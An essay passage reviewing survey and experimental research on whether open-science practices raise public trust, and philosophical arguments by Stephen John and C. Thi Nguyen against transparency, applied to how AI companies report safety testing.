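*Open science and public trust in science* (Rosman, Bosnjak and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of 504 Germans and an experiment with 588. Both found some evidence that open practices increase trust, though the experiment's results were inconsistent. The team also expected openness to reduce distrust of privately funded research but found no evidence that it did. This result matters most for AI companies because it suggests that publishing more may do little to overcome suspicion of their motives.

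Song, Markowitz and Taylor (2022) reported a clearer benefit in *Trusting on the Shoulders of Open Giants?*, where both academics and the public placed more trust in research that followed open practices. *Do Open-Science Badges Increase Trust in Scientists* (2022) describes experiments with 270 student teachers, 250 social scientists and 257 members of the public. Participants saw two of three versions: a paper with badges for open practices, one marked as not having earned them, and one with no badges. The badges affected trust as the researchers expected in all three groups. But the difference is easy to notice when people see two versions, and a newspaper reader usually sees one study and no badge.

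ZBW's *Open Science and the trust of the public in science*, a German research library's summary of work by Rosman and colleagues, concludes that openness can raise trust if somebody explains it. Researchers who spoke at SIPS (2025), a psychology conference, tested this idea on 276 people in Austria. Giving participants a short introduction to open science before they read summaries of psychological findings did not raise their trust as expected. But the sample was small. If the team compared two equal groups, it would probably have missed any effect smaller than about a fifth of a standard deviation, and a real effect could well be that small.

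Learning about openness can reduce trust. *No harm in being self-corrective* reviews one earlier experiment in which greater transparency had no effect on trust in psychology, and another in which people trusted psychology less after hearing about proposed reforms, perhaps because they were surprised that scientists weren't already doing these things. An AI company that announces it will start counting every safety test could get the same reaction.

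None of this shows that people trust the right research. Most of these experiments varied the signs of openness and not the quality of the work, so any extra trust was a response to those signs. To find out whether people trust better work more, researchers would have to show them sound and unsound studies, some open and some closed, and see whether openness helped them tell the difference. The evidence on quality is also discouraging, since Nuijten and colleagues found slightly more statistical inconsistencies in papers with public data. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50% of sound papers and 40% of unsound ones have open data. A reader who is 50% confident that a paper is sound should then become about 56% confident on learning that its data are open. A reader who becomes much more confident than that is assuming checks that may never have been done.

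People may be better at judging how scientists behave than how open a paper is. *Facets of Trust in Science* gave 564 Austrians scenarios about scientific practice and found that they could see researchers as ethical and competent even when the results were inconsistent. A company that reports a failed replication of its own safety test may therefore lose less respect than it expects.

### Two philosophers against transparency

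Stephen John argues in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018) that openness can make lay people believe fewer truths. Most people trust a scientific claim only if they think the scientists behaved as scientists should. But many have a false picture of good science, in which researchers seldom disagree and never rely on judgement. When they see how scientists really work, they mistake ordinary practice for misconduct and reject well-supported claims. John's main example is the publication of the Climatic Research Unit's emails, which persuaded many people that a sound temperature record was a fraud.

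John is right that this can happen, and METR's sevenfold figure could mislead people in a similar way even if it is correct. But the emails are an awkward example for a case against openness, because somebody took them without permission and they were damaging partly because the unit had spent years refusing requests for data. If the public learns that experts hid their disagreements to protect public confidence, it will probably trust them less than if it had known all along. John's argument also works only if the experts are reliable. A reader can assume that about climate science because many independent groups have checked it, but not about a company's unpublished claims about its own product. His worry is also about lay audiences, so it isn't an objection to publishing data that other experts will use.

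In *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen worries about how openness affects experts. Experts often act for reasons that only people with their training can appreciate. If they must justify every decision to outsiders, they may invent reasons that outsiders will accept, a kind of deception that the philosopher Onora O'Neill had already warned about. Or they may restrict themselves to decisions they can defend in public, and so stop using the part of their expertise that made them worth consulting. Nguyen thinks people who demand transparency rarely notice these harms, but he doesn't want to abolish it, because it also exposes bias and corruption.

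AI companies already face a version of this pressure. An engineer who has worked with a model for months may sense that something is wrong before any test shows it. If only published scores count, the company has a reason to ignore her and work on the scores. According to Lorica, Anthropic has a similar concern that limits on pretraining loss would lead developers to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

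One reply is that experts can be open about a judgement without pretending it is a measurement. METR did this when it published its guess about AI's share of the acceleration at Anthropic and called it very uncertain. Outsiders may not be able to reconstruct such a guess, but they can later compare it with what happens. Experts can also answer mainly to other experts, who can understand specialised reasons. How much transparency is worth its drawbacks depends on how much a source could gain by deceiving people. A company about to sell $81 billion of shares had more to gain than most university departments, so Nguyen's own reasoning supports asking it for more transparency.
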